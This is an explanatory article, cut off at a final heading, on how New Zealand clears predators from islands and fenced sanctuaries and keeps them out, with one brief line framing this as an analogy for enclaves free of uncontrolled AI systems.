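# New Zealand's predator-free islands and fenced sanctuaries, and what they suggest about enclaves free of uncontrolled AI

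## What are New Zealand's predator-free refuges, and what do they keep out?

New Zealand's predator-free refuges are islands and reserves that people have cleared of introduced predators and now guard against the animals' return. These predators are mammals, chiefly rats, stoats, weasels, ferrets, possums, cats and hedgehogs, that people brought to the country and that kill its native wildlife. New Zealand has 110 predator-free islands, according to the government's Department of Conservation (*Whenua Hou an inspiration for Rakiura wildlife recovery*, 2026). In *How pest-fenced ecosanctuaries and Predator Free 2050 can work together better* (2024), the ecologist John Innes counted another fourteen sanctuaries of more than 25 hectares behind predator-proof fences.

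Predators remain outside these refuges, and nobody can yet remove them everywhere, but New Zealand has six decades of practice at keeping chosen places free of them. Anyone trying to keep a network, site or territory free of AI systems that no person or organisation controls, while such systems ran elsewhere, would face a similar problem.

### Why the native animals are so exposed

Bats are New Zealand's only native land mammals. The other native animals evolved on isolated islands among predators that hunted by sight, and they defended themselves by freezing and using camouflage, as the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026) explains. A bird that sits still is hard for a hawk to see, but a rat or a stoat can find it by smell. Many of the birds also lost the ability to fly, and many native species live long and grow slowly, so a population that loses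 its young recovers slowly. More than 75% of native reptile, bird, bat and freshwater fish species are now threatened or at risk.

The birds' long lives also hid the damage. Predators took the eggs and chicks while the adults survived, which left small, ageing populations that could last for decades, according to Predator Free NZ's *Ecosanctuaries in the spotlight*, a conservation trust's summary of a 2019 survey by Innes and others. Because many birds seemed to live alongside introduced mammals, ecologists into the 1970s suspected the mammals but could not be sure of their effect.

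Islands with only one kind of predator gave clearer evidence. Rats and mice never established on Secretary Island, in the far south-west, but at least six kinds of bird died out there after stoats arrived. Norbury, Glen and colleagues (2024), in *Insights paper*, a review of introduced predators for the Department of Conservation, attribute those losses to stoats alone. They also report that at each of two refuges, Maud Island and the fenced Orokonui sanctuary, a single litter of stoats wiped out the South Island saddlebacks.

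Reptiles and insects suffer too, often from animals that people think are harmless. Hedgehog droppings from one site in Otago contained up to ten skink feet, from a small native species. In one type of North Island forest, hedgehogs ate almost 90% of the invertebrates, by weight, that introduced mammals ate each night.

Some native species can tolerate more predators than others. Kiwi and tūī can persist where trapping keeps predators scarce, but the kākāpō, a large flightless parrot, and two forest birds, the tīeke (saddleback) and hihi (stitchbird), cannot. Rangers rescued the last kākāpō from Rakiura (Stewart Island) in 1997, and the largest population now lives on Whenua Hou, a small island nearby. Tīeke, hihi and the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, survived only on offshore islands until people reintroduced them to fenced sanctuaries on the mainland.

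### The predators

New Zealand has ten species of small mammalian predator. Most of the traits in the table below come from Norbury and colleagues. The heights and the mouse's ability to squeeze through gaps come from the New Zealand Association of Science Educators (2022), and the rest of the mouse's entry comes from Broome, Brown and colleagues (2021). The cat's weight comes from *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050*, an article on the pet-care site Kinship. The last column shows each animal's place in the national eradication programme.

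| Predator | Traits that matter for defence | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ship rat | Superb climber; the commonest rat on the mainland; persistently reinvades unfenced sites | Target |
| Norway rat | Larger than the ship rat and a poorer climber; swims about 2 km | Target |
| Kiore (Pacific rat) | Small; inconspicuous beside the larger rats, but can become abundant without them | Target |
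| Stoat | Gets up about 1 m; swims up to 5 km and travels up to 65 km overland; many females avoid traps | Target |
| Ferret | Hunts at night and rarely climbs; a rabbit fence stops it most of the time | Target |
| Weasel | Smaller than the stoat; breeds up to three times a year; most females escape traps | Target |
| Possum | Climbs well and leaps 1.2 m; breeds slowly and spreads at a moderate rate | Target |
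| Feral cat | Up to 7 kg; scales a 1.8 m fence and can dig | Target, newly added |
| Mouse | Squeezes through tiny gaps, stows away in cargo, may swim better than people thought, breeds fast | Research only |
| Hedgehog | Lives on the ground and eats mainly insects; easy to trap, though some individuals avoid traps | Research only |

Each kind of defence has to stop the animal best able to get past it. A fence must be high enough to stop cats and possums, and its mesh must be fine enough to stop mice. Stoats can swim, so an island needs 5 km of water around it to count as safe, which rules out many islands close to the coast.

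The faster a predator breeds, the less time people have to respond once it gets into a refuge. Weasels got into the Brook Waimārama Sanctuary, a fenced forest in Nelson, and within a year reached a higher density than any recorded elsewhere in the country. The sanctuary still had mice, and weasel numbers can rise quickly when mice are plentiful.

The predators also limit one another's numbers, which complicates removing only some of them. Ship rats can increase after people remove possums, and mice can increase after people remove rats. Norbury and colleagues think Rakiura may even have a few undetected mice, because three species of rat keep their numbers low. Managers of fenced sanctuaries and of many islands therefore try to remove every introduced mammal at once, though they often fail to get rid of mice.

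### The kinds of refuge, from most to least isolated

Remote islands are the easiest to keep free of predators. In 2001, the department cleared Norway rats from Campbell Island, which covers 11,300 hectares in the subantarctic ocean far south of the mainland. Norbury and colleagues attribute that success largely to the absence of reinvasion, meaning a new arrival that leads to a breeding population. Rats cannot swim that far, so the remaining danger is that a rat arrives with people and their supplies.

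Predators can reach nearshore islands by swimming or by boat. Whenua Hou, one of the country's most valuable refuges, is three kilometres from Rakiura, which still has rats, feral cats and possums. That gap is wider than a Norway rat usually swims, so boats are the likelier route, and the public may not land on Whenua Hou. Where the gap is narrower, rats can swim across. Managers removed all three species of rat from Pearl Island, but swimming rats recolonised it. Stoats are even harder to keep out. People have cleared them from 15 islands of more than 100 hectares, but stoats have since swum back to almost all of these. Norbury and colleagues conclude that no such clearance is permanent while the neighbouring mainland still has stoats.

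On the mainland, sanctuaries rely on fences instead of the sea to keep mammals out. Innes counted seven sanctuaries completely enclosed by a ring fence, most of them under 500 hectares. The largest by far is Maungatautari, a forested mountain in Waikato, with 3,400 hectares inside a 47 km fence. Ring-fenced sanctuaries aim to exclude an average of 13.7 mammal species, including deer and rabbits. Innes concludes that the fence "keeps out most mammals most of the time", which is less than advertisers promised in 2000, when they said such fences would end trapping and poisoning.

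A peninsula fence runs across the neck of a headland, and the sea forms the rest of the barrier. This design protects more land per metre of fence, but animals can get round the ends. At Tāwharanui, north of Auckland, 2.5 km of fence protects 588 hectares, and stoats have invaded repeatedly because the fence does not meet the sea, according to Predator Free NZ's *Fenced sanctuaries*. Innes counted seven of these as well. By that count, nobody has built a fenced sanctuary of either kind larger than 25 hectares since 2016.

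The last type of refuge is the unfenced area, protected only by traps, poison and any nearby rivers or coast. New Zealanders call the older ones "mainland islands". The 2019 survey listed 51, most of which keep predator numbers low but never reach zero. At Ark in the Park, a forest west of Auckland, the rat tracking index (the share of baited, inked tunnels that record rat footprints) averaged 4.6% inside the project and 53.5% outside. Some birds can live with the number of rats that remain inside, but tīeke need far fewer.

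Newer unfenced projects aim for zero predators. The Department of Conservation distinguishes *elimination*, in which people have removed all resident predators and newcomers still arrive but do not breed, from *eradication*, in which no animal of the species remains in a defined area for a set period. Without a fence or a wide stretch of water, elimination is the realistic aim. On the Russell Peninsula in Northland, a community project runs 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations and has freed about 1,000 hectares of rats, according to the department's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026). Rats still arrive now and then, by boat or by swimming. The project also depends on permission from about 1,000 landowners, any of whom can refuse at any moment, according to its technical adviser, Nik Minchin.

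### From one small island to a national goal

The first successful eradication was almost incidental. Don Merton of the New Zealand Wildlife Service removed Norway rats from Maria Island, near Auckland, in 1959, though this wasn't confirmed until 1964. Russell and Broome (2016), in *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand*, give more weight to a disaster in 1963, when ship rats reached Big South Cape Island, off Rakiura, most likely on a vessel from the South Island. Several native species died out, and the invasion persuaded conservationists that rats on an island were an emergency. The rats were not removed from Big South Cape until 2006.

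Clearances became more common in the 1980s and 1990s, once managers had slow-acting poisons and helicopters with satellite navigation to spread them. By the time Russell and Broome wrote, people had cleared introduced mammals from 117 islands. The department now counts 110 predator-free islands, which is consistent with the earlier figure because that one counts clearance operations, including some on islands that mammals later reinvaded. The cleared islands were mostly small and uninhabited. Clearing them raised the predator-free share of offshore island area from 0.5% in 1963 to about 10%. Clearing Rakiura and Great Barrier Island, which both have residents, would raise it to 50%.

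Fences followed, with trials beginning in 1994. In 1999 Zealandia, a valley in suburban Wellington, completed an 8.6 km fence. It was the first on the mainland to protect a sanctuary of its size against all introduced mammals. Maungatautari's fence followed in 2006. By 2011 the department had also removed eight species from Rangitoto and Motutapu, two joined islands near Auckland, in a single campaign.

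In 2016 the government adopted Predator Free 2050, which has the much larger aim of ridding the entire country of its most damaging introduced predators by mid-century.

### The 2050 goal in 2026

The goal still stands, and the department published a new strategy for it in March 2026. The target list now has eight species: the three rats, the three mustelids (stoats, weasels and ferrets), possums and, for the first time, feral cats. The Conservation Minister, Tama Potaka, had announced the addition of cats in November 2025. 1News' *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy* (2025) called this a sharp change of policy. Mice and hedgehogs went onto a separate research list. Norbury and colleagues had recommended targeting all ten species during the research phase, because removing only some could allow the others to multiply.

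Progress has been slower than the government planned. Its first strategy, in 2020, set seven goals for 2025, and the Department of Conservation reports that the government met two: a million more hectares of mainland under predator suppression, and effective tools for farmland. It did not clear every uninhabited offshore island, and concentrated instead on preparing to clear Auckland Island, a 46,000-hectare subantarctic island whose clearance would more than double the country's pest-free island area. It also missed the goal of clearing 20,000 hectares of mainland and defending them without fences. A project in south Westland appears to have done this since, and independent verification is under way.

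The New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) mentions continuing support for more than 20 large-scale projects, but the obstacle is technical as much as financial. Norbury and colleagues judged that current tools make eradication from the mainland plausible for possums and perhaps ferrets. They could not reach a verdict on kiore, which some Māori communities value as a treasured species, and they considered eradicating the other seven predators beyond current capability. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 National Action Plan 2026–2030* states, "An achievable and sustainable path to national eradication is not yet known."

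Meanwhile, the department suppresses predators where it can and accepts that they will return. It planned its largest programme yet for 2026/27, after South Island beech forests dropped a heavy crop of seed, which feeds the rats that stoats eat. The programme covers one million hectares, which the New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) puts at 12% of public conservation land.

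## How is a refuge cleared of predators, and how is that confirmed?

Clearing a refuge means removing every predator, whereas suppression on the open mainland can succeed by killing nine rats in ten. If a tenth of the rats on an island survive, they breed and repopulate it. Broome, Golding and colleagues (2017) write in *Rat eradication using aerial baiting*, the Department of Conservation's manual for this work, that eradication "must remove the last individual".

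Clearing a refuge of predators can succeed only under three conditions. People must be able to reach every animal, including those under houses, on sea stacks and halfway down cliffs. They must kill the animals faster than the survivors can breed, and they must stop more from arriving.

Poison spread from the air kills nearly every rodent within a few weeks, far faster than they can breed. Trapping and shooting, the usual methods for cats and goats, take longer, so hunters have to kill animals faster than they are born for months or years. Whether an island is worth clearing often depends on the risk of new arrivals. As a rule of thumb, Broome and colleagues expect any species of rat to swim 50 metres frequently. At 500 metres, ship rats will arrive now and then, and Norway rats may arrive every year. Only several kilometres of water rules out swimming. Managers also need quarantine in place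 before the operation starts, because rats can arrive on the ship that brings the bait.

### Spreading the bait

Most rodent eradications in New Zealand use helicopters to spread poisoned cereal pellets over the whole island. Pilots had dropped bait for years to control rabbits and possums, but conservationists thought they could not eradicate a species that way. Garden, McClelland and Broome (2019) credit purpose-built spreading buckets, better pellets, satellite guidance and new poisons with making eradication from the air possible.

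The usual poison is brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting. It takes days to act, so a rat has usually eaten a lethal dose before it feels ill. Brodifacoum can also kill birds and other vertebrates that eat the pellets or the poisoned rodents, according to *Anticoagulant residues associated with an attempted rodent eradication*. Managers therefore have to weigh those losses before using it.

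Preparation takes far longer than the baiting. Managers commission a feasibility study and have outside experts review it. They trap some rats and keep DNA samples, which may later help them tell surviving rats from new arrivals. They list every cave, building and offshore rock that needs separate treatment, and tick each one off once somebody has baited it. They schedule the baiting for winter or early spring, when rats are scarce, food is short and few females are breeding.

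Each helicopter carries a bucket with a spinning disc that throws bait pellets up to 50 metres to either side. The pilot flies parallel lines, spaced so that neighbouring swaths overlap by half. Every spot should get bait from two passes, which makes a gap less likely if the bucket jams briefly or the wind gusts. For rats, the first drop spreads 8 kg per hectare. The coast gets an extra pass, and so do slopes steeper than 50 degrees, because their surface area is larger than their area on a map.

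The team checks the flight lines the same day and fills any gaps. For ship rats, that usually means any gap wider than 15 metres. If possible, they cover the whole island in one day, so that no rat can wander from unbaited ground to a place where the bait has already gone. They also want three nights without much rain.

About ten days later they repeat the drop at 4.5 kg per hectare, flying on a different heading so any gaps fall in different places. The second drop is insurance against a downpour, and it also reaches young rats that were still in the nest during the first. Winter weather often delays it, and the interval averaged 21 days across 27 past operations.

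### Campbell Island: one drop over 11,300 hectares

The standard treatment was impractical on Campbell Island, which lies more than 700 km from the mainland, has cliffs over 250 metres high and gets rain on more than 300 days a year. Pete McClelland, who led the 2001 operation, recalls that the planners chose a single drop of 6 kg of bait per hectare, with swaths that still overlapped by half. Trials had shown that this would expose every rat to a lethal dose.

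Even so, the operation needed 120 tonnes of bait, far more than any earlier island project. Three helicopters spread it, one assigned to the cliffs, and a fourth carried bait to the loading sites. The team of 14, plus four pilots, lived in an abandoned weather station. They emptied 30 kg bags into the buckets by hand because the peat was too soft for loading machinery. The plan, published as Scoop's *Campbell Island Rat Eradication Information Sheet*, called for about seven fine days of flying and allowed up to three and a half months to get them, but the team finished in one month.

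The department then waited two years. Scoop's *Campbell Island conservation sanctuary rat free* reported that a field team spent months surveying and trapping, and the government declared the island clear in May 2003. The eradication was still the country's largest on an island more than two decades later, according to the Department of Conservation's *Celebrating 20 years of Aotearoa New Zealand’s largest island eradication of predators* (2024).

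Besides being isolated, Campbell had only one species of rat, its feral cats had died out, and the department had already removed the sheep. These advantages offset the island's size and weather.

### Brook Waimārama: a forest behind a fence

The Brook Waimārama Sanctuary is much smaller, at 690 hectares, but it had many more species to remove and has predators just outside its fence. *Spatial distribution of probable ship rat reinvaders in a pest-fenced ecosanctuary* (Nathan, Schadewinkel and Mulgan, 2025) describes the clearance. The sanctuary completed its 14.4 km fence in 2016. Helicopters spread brodifacoum bait three times in 2017, at 16 kg per hectare on 2 September and 8 kg per hectare on both 5 and 18 October. The total of 32 kg per hectare was more than five times Campbell's planned rate. The bait also killed stoats, possums, cats and hedgehogs, some of which had eaten poisoned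 prey, and staff used other methods as well.

Three weeks after the last drop, staff began an intensive hunt for survivors. They used 2,041 inked tracking tunnels, set 50 metres apart on lines 100 metres apart, or about three per hectare, along with more than 400 traps. They checked everything weekly for eight weeks, then added 370 chew cards, which record tooth marks, and checked monthly for another four months. At the same density, Campbell would have needed more than 33,000 tunnels, which helps explain why managers of remote islands prefer to wait and look later.

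Staff detected no mice in the roughly six months after the last bait, though mice have since re-established. Staff concluded that the rats had gone too. But in early April 2018, at the end of that period, rat tracks appeared in the tunnels, and later that month a trap caught a female rat. Her capture alone could not show whether she had survived the poison or got past the fence.

### Henderson Island: a near miss

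Attempts to eradicate rats rarely fail in New Zealand. Broome and colleagues counted 107 that dropped the poison brodifacoum from the air, and only one may have failed, though rats later reinvaded some of the islands. One well-documented failure was on Henderson, a 43 km² British island in the South Pacific, where the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds dropped 75 tonnes of bait in August 2011. Fieldworkers stayed for three months and saw no rats. Seven months after the drop, a visitor saw one, and the rat population has since recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000.

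Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, looked for the cause. They compared DNA from Henderson's rats, sampled before and after the operation, with samples from other Pacific islands, and found no sign that new rats had arrived. They also fed brodifacoum to 50 rats caught on Henderson in 2013. Every rat that received at least 0.2 mg per kilogram of body weight died, so the animals were not resistant. Half a pellet would have killed an average rat, and the helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets for every rat.

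The DNA also gave an estimate of how many rats had survived. The frequencies of gene variants shift by chance, and they shift more when fewer animals breed. The shift on Henderson implied about 50 breeding rats, or 60 to 80 rats in total. The estimate of 50 could be off by about 30 either way, so the true range for the total is wider than 60 to 80.

On these figures the bait killed roughly 99.9% of the rats and left about one for every 60 hectares, in very dense vegetation, so it's not surprising that people living on the island missed them. Amos and colleagues think a few rats either never found a pellet or preferred natural food. Natural food runs short less reliably on a warm island than in a New Zealand winter, and managers must commit to a baiting date months in advance.

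### Why mice so often survive

Mice are harder to eradicate than rats. Nearly all of New Zealand's fenced sanctuaries have struggled to remove every mouse, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Lessons from ecosanctuaries*.

One reason is that a mouse may use less than a fifth of a hectare, so a gap in the bait that a rat would cross can contain a mouse's entire range. On Mokoia Island in 1989, managers set bait stations 50 metres apart to suit Norway rats, and discovered mice only after the rats had died. Mice also nibble, move on and return later, and they need more brodifacoum for their weight than rats do, as *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) explains. Other animals or the weather may therefore destroy the bait before a mouse has eaten a lethal dose.

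New Zealand's method for mice uses two drops of at least 8 kg of bait per hectare each, at least 14 days apart, with swaths overlapping by half in both. For about 15 years from 2007, nearly all attempts to eradicate mice worldwide succeeded. Then attempts failed on Gough Island in the South Atlantic in 2021 and on Midway Atoll in the North Pacific in 2023, although both broadly followed best practice.

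Specialists who met in New Zealand in November 2023 found no single cause for the failures on Gough and Midway. They had evidence that some mice could not get enough bait and that some would not eat it. Slugs ate the bait on Gough, and cockroaches and isopods ate it on Midway. Mice on both islands had also learned to feed on seabirds, and may have found the cereal bait less attractive. Springer and colleagues say that many eradication projects have planned for success and so measured too little to explain a failure.

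Eradicating mice does not always take more bait. In 2019, managers cleared them from Maud Island with half the recommended amount. Mice are also not always harder to remove than rats. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* reports that managers removed mice from five of the six fenced sites where they tried, and rats from eight of eleven.

The last few mice or rats are very hard to find. *The LAST Mile* (Birand, Hay and colleagues, 2026) proposes following the poison with releases of genetically modified male mice. In the best-performing design, which is still theoretical, a female that conceives by one of these males dies during pregnancy. In a simulation of a 125-hectare island with 11,000 mice, this design finished the eradication in under 2.3 years, given intensive releases and monitoring.

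### The global record

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 eradication events on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. An event means one species or group on one island, so an island with rats and cats counts twice. The paper reports that 88% of completed attempts without later reinvasion succeeded (1,081 of 1,227).

That calculation leaves out 167 eradications that succeeded before the animals reinvaded, and 156 attempts that were planned, unfinished or awaiting confirmation. The success rate rises slightly, to about 90%, if the reinvaded islands count as successes, and falls to 78% if only islands that stayed clear count. The last column below gives the second rate for the main predators, using the counts from Spatz and colleagues.

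| Target | Removed, no reinvasion | Removed, then reinvaded | Failed | Reported success rate | Share that stayed clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96% | 84% |
| All species | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

More rat clearances have been undone by reinvasion than have failed outright. The failure rate is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because people tend not to publish failures. The success rate was lower on inhabited islands, at 82%. The figures cover only whole islands, so they are of little use for estimating the odds of success inside a fence.

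### When finding nothing is good evidence

Nobody can search every burrow, so managers who find no rats have to judge how likely the site is to be clear. That depends on the prior probability, *p*, assigned before the survey, that the site was already clear, and on the surveillance sensitivity, *S*, the probability that the survey would detect a predator if one were there.

A survey can find nothing for two reasons. The site may be clear, which has probability *p*. Or a predator may be present and the survey may miss it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*). The probability that the site is clear, given that the survey found nothing, is therefore:

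*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*))

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.9. Out of 100 such sites, 80 are clear and 20 still have rats. The surveys detect rats at 18 of those 20 and find nothing at the other 82 sites. Since 80 of those 82 are clear, a survey that finds nothing raises the probability that a site is clear from 80% to about 98%.

With a poor survey, where *S* is only 0.2, the surveys detect rats at four of the 20 sites that have them. They find nothing at the other 96 sites, of which 80 are clear, so a survey that finds nothing raises the manager's confidence only from 80% to about 83%. Raising it from 80% to 99% would take a sensitivity of about 0.96.

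Repeated checks help, but less than they would if each check were independent. Eight independent weekly checks, each with a 30% chance of detecting a rat, would together have about a 94% chance of detecting it. But a rat that avoids traps one week will probably avoid them the next. One female at Brook Waimārama escaped the regular traps for several months while she raised young.

After the original clearance there, Nathan and colleagues estimated a probability of over 95% that the rats were gone, "given reasonable assumptions". The models behind such estimates need figures for how far rats roam when few other rats are around. Field data on this are scarce, so modellers have often relied on expert opinion.

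Waiting also raises sensitivity, because survivors breed and become easier to find. New Zealand managers normally wait at least two breeding seasons, about two years for rats, before making a special effort to look. Broome and colleagues argue that a small search made late gives a good deal of confidence, far more than even a huge one made too early. They also treat the return of vulnerable native birds as evidence. On Campbell, snipe flew back from a nearby islet within two years.

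How sure managers need to be that the predators are gone depends on what they plan to do next. They can release a common bird with little risk even if it is too early, but the same mistake with a critically endangered bird could be disastrous. The long wait before confirming an eradication gives new rats time to arrive, so if rats are found later, it is harder to tell whether they survived the eradication or arrived afterwards.

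### Telling survivors from new arrivals

If a rat turns up after a clearance, managers need to know whether it survived the poisoning or got through quarantine later. They can often find out with genetic tests. Some gene variants are more common in rats on one island than on another, so researchers can work out which population a rat most probably came from. To do this, they need DNA from the rats that lived there before the clearance and from rats in the places a new arrival might have come from.

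In *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago*, Sjodin, Irvine and colleagues (2020) used genetics to trace the source of rats on the small Bischof Islands, off western Canada. People had tried to clear Norway rats from the islands in 2003 and 2011, but cameras later recorded rats there again. The researchers compared 21 of the new rats with 28 collected before the 2011 attempt and with rats from nearby islands. None of the new rats matched the original population. Twenty matched rats from Lyell Island, and one matched rats from Richardson Island. Better baiting on the Bischofs would not have stopped rats arriving from other islands, so the researchers recommend clearing some neighbouring islands together.

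The method works less well when the residents and their neighbours are closely related, as is likely at a new fenced sanctuary. The fence at Brook Waimārama had stood for only about a year before the poisoning, so rats inside and outside would have had little time to diverge genetically.

Nathan and colleagues instead tested whether the rats in the sanctuary came from one mother. They used nine genetic markers to compare a female that had recently given birth with 16 other rats caught in 2018 and 2019. Offspring must share a variant with their mother at every marker, and an unrelated rat has about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so. Twelve of the 16 rats matched the female at every marker. The other four, including both rats caught in 2018, did not, so she was not the mother of all the rats.

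The test could not show where she or the unrelated rats came from. Nathan and colleagues think the two caught in 2018 were probably new arrivals, because months of intensive searching had found no rats before them. One was a male trapped three weeks after a falling tree broke the fence 450 metres away. But the researchers could not rule out that the two had survived the poisoning. They suggest feeding rats outside the fence a harmless bait that leaves a detectable mark in their bodies. A marked rat found inside must have crossed the fence, but an unmarked one could have come from either side.

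## How does a predator-proof fence work, and how does it fail?

A predator-proof fence has fine mesh to stop animals going through it, a buried skirt to stop them going under it and a steel hood along the top to stop them going over it. Gates let people, vehicles and streams through. While all these parts are intact, very few animals get past them. Most known entries have followed damage or a mistake, so a sanctuary's safety depends largely on how soon staff find and close an opening.

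### The parts of the fence

The "Kiwi" fence, which the New Zealand company Xcluder built around Maungatautari, is one of the best-documented designs. *Multiple-Species Exclusion Fencing and Technology for Mainland Sites* (Day and MacGibbon, 2007) describes its parts and the experiments behind them. Day and MacGibbon both worked for Xcluder.

The mesh must be fine enough to stop mice, the smallest animals the fence is meant to keep out. Day and MacGibbon put mice on one side of a mesh panel, with food, water and shelter on the other, and watched for up to 24 hours. All of the young mice and 71% of the adults got through holes 10 mm square. One young mouse squeezed through a gap only 7.1 mm wide. The researchers therefore allowed no gap wider than 6 mm anywhere in the fence, and chose stainless steel mesh with holes of 6 by 25 mm. Zealandia's original woven mesh had some holes wider than 6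 mm, and mice got back in.

The skirt is a strip of mesh, at least 300 mm wide, running outward from the foot of the fence just below the surface. Rabbits can dig beneath a metre of mesh buried vertically, but a horizontal skirt stops them because digging animals start at the base of the fence. When they hit mesh, they dig a little further out, then give up and try another spot along the fence. In the trials, no animal began a hole more than 250 mm out, even after three weeks. The skirt works only because animals don't look for its outer edge. When a log lay along that edge, rats dug against the log, accidentally got beneath the mesh and escaped.

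The fence is 2 m high because a cat can jump 1.8 m from the ground. Cats, possums, rats, stoats and mice can also climb mesh, so the fence is topped with a smooth steel hood that juts out 330 mm towards them. To get past it, an animal must lean out backwards and pull itself up around the hood with nothing to grip. Cats could reach around the hood but could not hold on.

The hood faces only outward, which makes the fence much easier to leave than to enter. In 2006 researchers released six ship rats, one at a time, inside a fenced section of Maungatautari that had no predators. Four jumped back out, according to Sanctuaries NZ's *Behaviour of invader ship rats behind fences at Maungatautari*.

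People and vehicles enter through double gates, so that one door can stay shut while the other is open. Streams, of which Maungatautari has 42, pass through culverts or water gates. Each gate is also a possible gap in the fence. *Cost-effectiveness of exclusion fencing for stoat and other pest control* (Clapperton and Day, 2001) points out that extra vehicle and pedestrian gates make a reserve easier to maintain but increase the risk that somebody leaves one open.

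### Trials with captive animals

Before settling on this design, Day and MacGibbon tested a fence that relied on electric wires. They put wild-caught animals in pens about 12 m across (smaller for rodents), with the outer face of the fence turned inward. Some animals were left alone with food and shelter for up to three weeks, while others were watched by an observer in a tower. In the harshest version, a handler stayed in the pen, which pushed the animals to try every way they could to escape. The table shows how many of the main predators each fence held.

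| Animal | Held by the electric fence | Held by the "Kiwi" fence |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 8 of 13 | 167 of 167 |
| Ship rat | 2 of 5 | 87 of 87 |
| Norway rat | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 |
| Stoat | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Ferret | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Hedgehog | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Possum | 13 of 25 | 42 of 42 |
| Cat | 1 of 13 | 58 of 58 |

The electric fence held the poor climbers, but most of the good climbers got past it. Three of the four stoats ran through the wires so fast that they passed between pulses. One possum got over after taking 42 shocks. Dent (2020) describes an earlier trial in which a similar fence held only 42% of possums when researchers put them under pressure. Day and MacGibbon concluded that a shock won't deter an animal that wants to cross badly enough, and that a reliable fence has to be one the animal physically can't cross.

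The perfect scores for the "Kiwi" fence are stronger evidence for cats than for stoats. If one cat in 20 could get over, all 58 cats tested would fail only about 5% of the time. But the researchers tested only two stoats, and if one stoat in five could get past the fence, both would still fail 64% of the time. They did not test weasels. For mice on bare lava in Hawaii, they had to modify the skirt before the fence held every mouse.

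Day and MacGibbon gave more weight to 18 places where Xcluder fences were already in use, some with stoats and weasels living just outside. Staff at these sites linked every intruder they found to a known opening. That is good evidence for the design, although staff can easily blame a known opening for an animal that got in some other way. Also, 16 of the 18 fences had stood for only four years or less.

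Zero Invasive Predators, a company that develops ways to clear predators from the mainland, later tested whether a lower, cheaper fence would work where cats were not a target. *Low height predator fencing* (Agnew and Nichols, 2018) reports that a hooded fence only 1.1 m high held 20 of 21 possums, eight of nine stoats and all 12 ship rats tested at that height.

The stoats that escaped, at this height or lower, exploited small flaws. They climbed into a tight corner and leapt across it to the hood on the other side. One stoat used a rivet hole that the builders had missed. Another escaped by jumping from a wooden batten, which reduced the hood's overhang from 250 mm to about 220 mm.

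Day and MacGibbon had seen the same behaviour at corners. Animals in their pens ran along the base of the fence until it changed direction, and made more than 75% of their escape attempts at the corners. In right-angled corners, stoats, possums and cats all got past smooth steel 600 mm wide by jumping off one wall onto the other. Many animals also learned by trial and error, trying one method repeatedly before giving up and trying another. Builders seldom need such tight corners in the field, but the trials show that an average stretch of fence can't reliably indicate how secure its weakest point is.

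Cheaper materials can also make a fence less effective. Zero Invasive Predators' *Driving Down the Costs of Predator Fences* describes a trial of an 800 mm mesh fence topped with a strip of aluminium. The fence contained 18 of 22 ship rats. That might reduce the number of rats reaching a sanctuary, but it would not keep the sanctuary free of them.

### Trees, floods and wear

Falling trees cause most of the serious damage at Maungatautari. Day and MacGibbon list at least 12 events there over three years that could have let a predator in. Trees caused ten, and the other two were a vehicle gate left open and a water gate that jammed open.

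More recently the sanctuary had 22 breaches in 12 months, the most in its history and more than double the normal number, according to its chief executive, Helen Hughes. Trees caused 95% of the breaches, and some of those trees were rimu more than 700 years old (Cambridge News, *Under pressure*, 2026). Innes counts 17 "fence breaches by mammals" for 2022/23, so the two counts may use different definitions.

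Twenty-two breaches a year is an average of one every 17 days, but they aren't evenly spaced. In Waikato Regional Council's *Sanctuary Mountain Maungatautari*, James Matthews, who leads the fence maintenance team, recalls a night when ten trees fell on the fence. A crew that can reach one gap quickly may struggle to reach ten in the dark, in the same weather that brought the trees down.

The clean-up after a storm can also take maintenance staff away from the fence. In February 2026, the strongest winds in more than a decade toppled pines as tall as 30 m at Zealandia. Managers took the fence maintenance team off its normal work to help clear the tracks, according to RNZ's *Wellington eco-sanctuary Zealandia facing huge bill after wild winds hit region* (2026). Zealandia plans to rebuild its fence to withstand the winds it expects in future.

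At Maungatautari, staff keep the forest one metre back from the fence so that branches don't damage it or give animals a way across. Once a year a tractor reaches over the fence with a mowing arm, and workers cut other branches by hand. The gap makes little difference when a large tree falls, but felling every tree tall enough to hit the fence would mean cutting into the forest that the sanctuary exists to protect.

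Water gates have to let streams through the fence and keep animals out, but debris carried by floods can jam them open. Waikato Regional Council calls them "the weakest part of the fence", and staff have fitted them with alarms and check them regularly. Running water can also wash soil away from under the mesh. At Young Nick's Head, a peninsula sanctuary on the North Island's east coast, Day and MacGibbon blame erosion for an opening that let mice return and re-establish themselves.

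Other damage builds up slowly. Lichen and moss grow on the steel hood and give climbing animals something to grip, so staff at Maungatautari blast it clean with water. Rivets hold the hood's sections together, but as the fence shifts, small gaps and footholds appear that someone has to find and fix.

Rust damages a fence even more slowly. The stainless steel mesh resists corrosion, but Clapperton and Day allowed for replacing it after 15 years, and expected a fence to last 15 to 25 years before major reconstruction. Maungatautari's fence was 20 years old in 2026. Staff there have already been replacing old wooden battens with aluminium ones and adding posts between sections.

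### People and open ends

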